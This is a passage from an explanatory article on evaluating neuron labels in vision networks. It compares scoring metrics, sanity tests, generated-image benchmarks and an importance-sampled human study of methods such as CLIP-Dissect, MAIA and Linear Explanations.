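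Dalal and colleagues checked whether such margins hold for other images by comparing the web pictures with 1,050 photos from ADE20K, the collection they had used to train the network. The table gives the percentage of images lacking the concept that still activated the neuron above a fifth of its maximum. For "building", two neurons had to be active at once.

| Label | Web pictures | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
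| building | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% |

A margin from one image set can be far too low for another. For "buffet" and "crosswalk", the rate of false alarms more than doubled between image sets. The rate was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 tests, which covered 33 labels at four levels of activation. Dalal and colleagues then ran a combined test only on the cases that had already passed, so its very strong result adds little.

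They also misinterpret the margin. For "buffet", they write that if the neuron is active above a fifth of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. But 12% is the share of photos without a buffet that activate the neuron, and most photos have no buffet. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 photos show a buffet and all 100 activate the neuron. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 photos would activate it too, so about 92% of detections would be wrong. To publish a useful error rate, researchers would also have to estimate how common the concept is in the images where people will use the label.

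Combining neurons reduces the false alarms. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", is active for 55% of pictures without skyscrapers. Only 29% of those pictures activate neurons 22, 54 and 63 together, while 95% of skyscraper pictures still do. The combination detects skyscrapers well, but its label applies to the group and doesn't show what each neuron responds to.

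## Why common tests miss wrong labels

Nearly every labelling method comes with a test that appears to show its labels are good, but many of these tests can't detect labels that are too broad, and others can't detect ones that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, which cover the tests in 19 earlier studies, and found only five that reliably detect both errors.

### Rating the strongest images

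The most common human test, which asks people whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images, measures only recall. Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all used versions of it. Using more raters or more careful ones wouldn't help the test detect a label that is too broad. For the unit that responds only to pets, raters would correctly say that the top images show animals, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

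The test is popular mainly because it is cheap. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, one person will check 15 images for about 6 cents. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, checking one label against all 50,000 images in a probing set would cost about $600.

### Deleting and adding images

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity tests that check the scores instead of the labels. The tests simulate labels that are too narrow or too broad, and both start with a unit, its correct label and a list of the images that fit that label.

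The missing-labels test deletes each image from the list with a probability of one half. If *m* of the *n* images are on the list, the extra-labels test adds each of the others with probability

$$\frac{m}{n-m}$$

so the list roughly doubles. A good score should fall in both tests. The size of the fall doesn't matter much, so the result is the share of units for which the score falls by more than a small amount:

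$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta s_k < -0.001\right]$$

Here *K* is the set of units, Δ*sₖ* is the average change in the score for unit *k*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. All scores are first rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The invented carton unit from earlier illustrates how some common scores behave. In a set of 10,000 images, its activation is 1 on the 100 carton images and 0 on the rest. Deleting half of the list of carton images leaves 50, and doubling the list gives 200.

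| Score | Correct list | Half deleted | As many added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Activation AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all images on which the label and the unit agree. *Activation AUC* is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it, with ties counted as half. The *mean activation difference* is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it.

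Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept exactly. They count a score as passing if it falls for more than 90% of units in every case. The table gives the results for real units.

| Score | Falls when images are deleted | Falls when images are added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Label AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
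| Correlation, mostly top images | 88% | 60% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Activation AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | no |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

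Label AUC reverses activation AUC by measuring how well the label separates active images from inactive ones. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Rank correlation uses the order of the activations, not their size. Of the five scores left out of the table, three failed and two gave unclear results. One of those two is related to the score that CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels.

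Recall never falls when images are added, because it counts only images that activate the unit. The 46% for precision is close to half, probably because random deletions don't change precision on average, so it rises or falls by chance. On the simulated units, where precision can't vary by chance, it never fell.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing is only a minimum requirement, so they also tried the scores on units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored many pairs of units and labels and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Correlation had the highest result at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. The result was 0.67 for recall and only 0.09 for rank correlation.

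Precision reached 0.80 in this second test, almost the same as F1 and IoU at 0.81, although it fails the first. This is probably because most of the wrong labels named something unrelated, which precision detects easily. A score that fails the first test can still detect a very bad label, but it is least reliable when the choice is between labels such as "dog", "pet" and "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues also have doubts about cosine similarity, despite its good results, because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

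### Rare concepts and convenient samples

Most of the failures occur because concepts are usually rare. In the carton example, 9,900 of the 10,000 images contain no carton and don't activate the unit. Accuracy weights each of these images the same as a carton image, so it stays near 1 however the list changes.

For an ideal unit, the effect of rarity is easy to calculate. If *f* is the share of images that contain the concept, then deleting half of the list changes two of the scores from 1 to

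$$\text{Correlation} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{2-f}} \qquad \text{Activation AUC} = 1 - \frac{f}{4-2f}$$

When half of all images contain the concept, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the AUC to 0.83, so both scores reveal the error. A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation set. For a concept that rare, the correlation still falls to 0.71, but the AUC falls by just 0.00025, which nobody would notice in practice.

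Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern with added images. For simulated units active on more than 10% of images, every score except recall passes the extra-labels test. The other failing scores start to fail as units become active on fewer images. This is a particular problem for sparse autoencoder features, which are rarely active.

Even correlation can miss wrong labels if the tester chooses the images badly. To save money, some tests of language-model neurons take half of their examples from the strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, correlation then fell for only 60% of units, down from nearly 100%.

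For example, suppose a unit responds to a concept found in 1% of images, and someone doubles the list of those images by adding another 1% of images at random. The top 25 images all contain the real concept, so the additions can only appear among the 25 random images. There is a 78% chance that none do, in which case the score doesn't change. The sample is almost the same as a set of top-activating images, so the score behaves much like recall.

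*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also scored labels for sparse autoencoder features on five strongly activating images and five random ones. The problem is probably milder there, because the researchers scored small patches, and even a strongly activating image has many patches that leave the feature inactive. Still, the generic labels that the method often produced may have scored too high.

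### Tests with generated images

Generated-image tests have the opposite bias. *CoSy*, a benchmark that many recent methods use, compares a unit's activations on generated pictures with its activations on control photos. Its two scores, activation AUC and the mean activation difference, both fail the missing-labels test.

The bias comes from counting only the generated pictures as examples of the label, even if some control photos show the same thing. If a unit that responds to all pets is labeled "dog", every generated dog activates it. Cats appear only by accident, among the control photos, and any that do are too few to have much effect.

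Such a test can even give the wrong label a higher score than the right one. Suppose the pet unit has an activation of 5 on dogs, 4 on cats and 0 on everything else. Its activation would average 5 on pictures made from "dog" and 4.5 on pictures made from "pet", if the latter showed equal numbers of dogs and cats.

A generated-image test and human ratings of top images would together catch many errors, but they would miss a narrow label that happens to fit all the top images, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats but most strongly to black ones.

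A method that uses generated images to find its labels has a further advantage in these tests. LINE searches for phrases whose generated images strongly activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, for LINE's search and for the *CoSy* test. LINE's average AUC over six models was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect.

Zaigrajew and colleagues checked how much the shared generator mattered by running LINE with a different one, FLUX.1, without changing the test. LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On real photos, its labels correlated about equally well with activations whichever generator it had used. The scores therefore probably fell because the two generators didn't match, rather than because the FLUX.1 labels were worse.

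The generators also differ in style. FLUX pictures look the most cinematic, while those from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 look more like ordinary photos. A phrase can do well with one generator partly because of lighting or composition that another wouldn't produce.

The swap removes only part of LINE's advantage, because with either generator LINE chooses labels by their effect on generated pictures and the test scores them by that effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues were right to add the correlation over real photos. LINE also came first there on average, but by a very small margin, with 0.047 against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect.

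### Comparing labels with people's descriptions

Another common test measures how similar a method's labels are to descriptions people wrote. Bai and colleagues found that giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher on this test than all the real methods.

A vague label can score higher than a correct one when the score is the label's average similarity to several people's descriptions. Suppose three people describe a neuron so differently that their text vectors are at right angles to one another, and one of them is exactly right. A label identical to the correct description has a similarity of 1 to that description and 0 to the other two, for an average of 0.33. A vague word whose vector lies exactly between the three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so its average is also 0.58.

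Researchers could also easily use this experiment to check other scores. If one fixed word scores better than labels written for each unit, the score mostly measures something other than accuracy. Correlation can't fail this way, because a label that fits every image equally has no variation to correlate with the activations.

### Asking people about ordinary images

*Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a human study that avoids most of these problems. The study tested labels for 100 neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Raters saw a label and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the labelled concept. The researchers then estimated the correlation between each neuron's activations and the presence of its labelled concept over the whole ImageNet validation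 set.

A random sample of images would have been nearly useless for this. If the label names one ImageNet class, there is an 84% chance that 180 random images will include no example of it. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The ideal sampling probability for image *xᵢ* is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\, \bar{c}_i|$$

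where *āᵢ* is the activation and *c̄ᵢ* the presence of the concept, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. An image that activates the neuron strongly and contains a rare concept therefore has a high chance of selection.

The presence of the concept is what the study is meant to find out, so the researchers use estimates from SigLIP to choose the images. They also mix in some uniform sampling:

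$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of picking image *x* in a uniform sample. In the final calculation, each image gets the weight *p(x)/q(x)*, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be picked counts one twentieth as much. The uniform part keeps every weight at or below 5, so a few images that SigLIP misjudged can't dominate the result. Uniform sampling needs about 13 times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

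The other difficulty was that raters made mistakes. In the first version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues used five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", to estimate that raters were wrong 13% of the time. In the final version, they used ten neurons and estimated an error rate of about 23%.

Rating errors are very damaging when a concept is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, and one person rates every image with a 23% chance of error. That person would mark 77 of the 100 images that contain the concept, but also 2,277 that don't. Even if a unit responded to exactly those 100 images and had the correct label, its correlation with the ratings would be only 0.13.

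The researchers reduced this problem by asking three people about each image and combining their answers with Bayes' rule. In the version that relies on people alone, every concept starts with a 5% probability of being present. That probability rises to 66% if all three raters select the image but only to 15% if two do, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present in either case.

The other version starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image. This usually gives more accurate results, but SigLIP's estimate can outweigh the raters' selections. If SigLIP gives a concept a 1% probability and all three raters select the image, the final probability is still only 27%.

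The study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with 180 images for each pair, and cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

### Which labels did best

An automated test with SigLIP first narrowed the candidates to five methods, all limited to one concept per label. One of them, INVERT (2023), chooses the class name or broader category with the highest activation AUC. The table shows the average correlations in the final version, with standard errors of around 0.01 for ResNet-50 and up to 0.02 for ViT-B/16.

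| Method | ResNet-50, people alone | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people alone | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The first version reported higher averages over the same four columns, with 0.19 for Linear Explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for each of the other three. In the final version, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect still rank first and second, with 0.16 and 0.12, and the other three score between 0.09 and 0.11.

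Linear Explanations, which fits labels to the whole range of activations, comes first in every column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it appears from the overall averages. It used a SigLIP model to help choose its labels, so a score that also relies on SigLIP is likely to favour it. When only human judgements count, the lead shrinks to 0.024 on the ResNet-50 and 0.009 on ViT-B/16. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 43% on ViT-B/16.

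A test without SigLIP gives similar results. The researchers repeated Bai and colleagues' experiment, which uses labels to find ResNet-50 neurons that can pick out classes from other image collections. For CIFAR-10, neurons found with Linear Explanations scored 0.787 on average, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. For Places365, Linear Explanations scored 0.727 and CLIP-Dissect 0.726. Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five, but CLIP-Dissect is close behind.

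The results for Describe-and-Dissect show how much the choice of test can matter. When people saw only the top images, they rated its labels well above CLIP-Dissect's. In the newer study's results, it was level with CLIP-Dissect in one column and behind in the other three. That study replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 in Describe-and-Dissect, but Llama 3.1 is probably at least as good at the task.

### Why language models didn't win

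Oikarinen and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that neither Describe-and-Dissect nor MAIA, the two methods in the study that use language models to write labels, beat the simpler methods. They suggest two reasons. Both methods concentrate on strongly activating images, so their labels are too specific and don't describe lower activations. The quality of their labels also varies more from one neuron to the next, and a few very bad labels pull down the average.

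The first reason is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect also ignores most of the activation range and still came second. However, its usual 100 images show more variety than the ten or fifteen that the other two start with. The study didn't test a language-model method with a wider range of images, which would be the obvious way to check.

The second reason has better support. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, but for other neurons MAIA returned phrases like "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could look for in a photo.

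The study may also have been a bit unfair to detailed labels. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that using non-expert raters could favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. Raters could easily look up a class name such as "ground beetle", as they were instructed to, but a phrase about style or arrangement is much harder to judge. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the ViT-B/16 labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images themselves.

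Both language-model methods used models that are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a current model could do. It does show that taking more time to label a unit doesn't guarantee a better label. CLIP-Dissect labelled the whole ResNet-50 layer in about five minutes, while MAIA would have needed about 255 hours.

### What a low correlation means

A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. This sounds terrible, but a label can be right about the strongest responses and still have a low correlation if its concept is rare. Suppose images with the concept activate the unit *d* standard deviations more than other images do, on average, and activations vary equally within both groups. If a share *f* of the images contain the concept, the correlation is

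$$\rho = \frac{d\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2 f(1-f)}}$$

With a very large difference of five standard deviations, the correlation is 0.83 if 10% of the images contain the concept, 0.45 if 1% do, and 0.16 if 0.1% do, as with a single ImageNet class.

The same formula helps explain how LINE's labels could have an average AUC of 0.95 and an average correlation of 0.047. If activations follow a bell curve in both groups, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. For a concept as rare as one ImageNet class, that gives a correlation of about 0.07. So LINE's labels may well name things that activate the units much more than a typical photo does, but explain almost none of the units' ordinary variation.

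Rater errors lower the scores further, as does any failure of SigLIP to recognise a concept. The averages are therefore better for comparing methods on the same set of neurons than for judging how good the labels are. Even comparisons between networks are risky, because the concepts may be rarer in one than in the other.

The low scores also partly reflect the neurons themselves. In the same study, one ViT-B/16 neuron seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, and its best label scored above 0.5. No ResNet-50 neuron came close. The researchers think this is because ResNet-50 neurons are active on more images and more often respond to several things. One, for example, is active for both trains and invertebrates. Even the best one-concept label for such a neuron would leave a large part of its activations unexplained.
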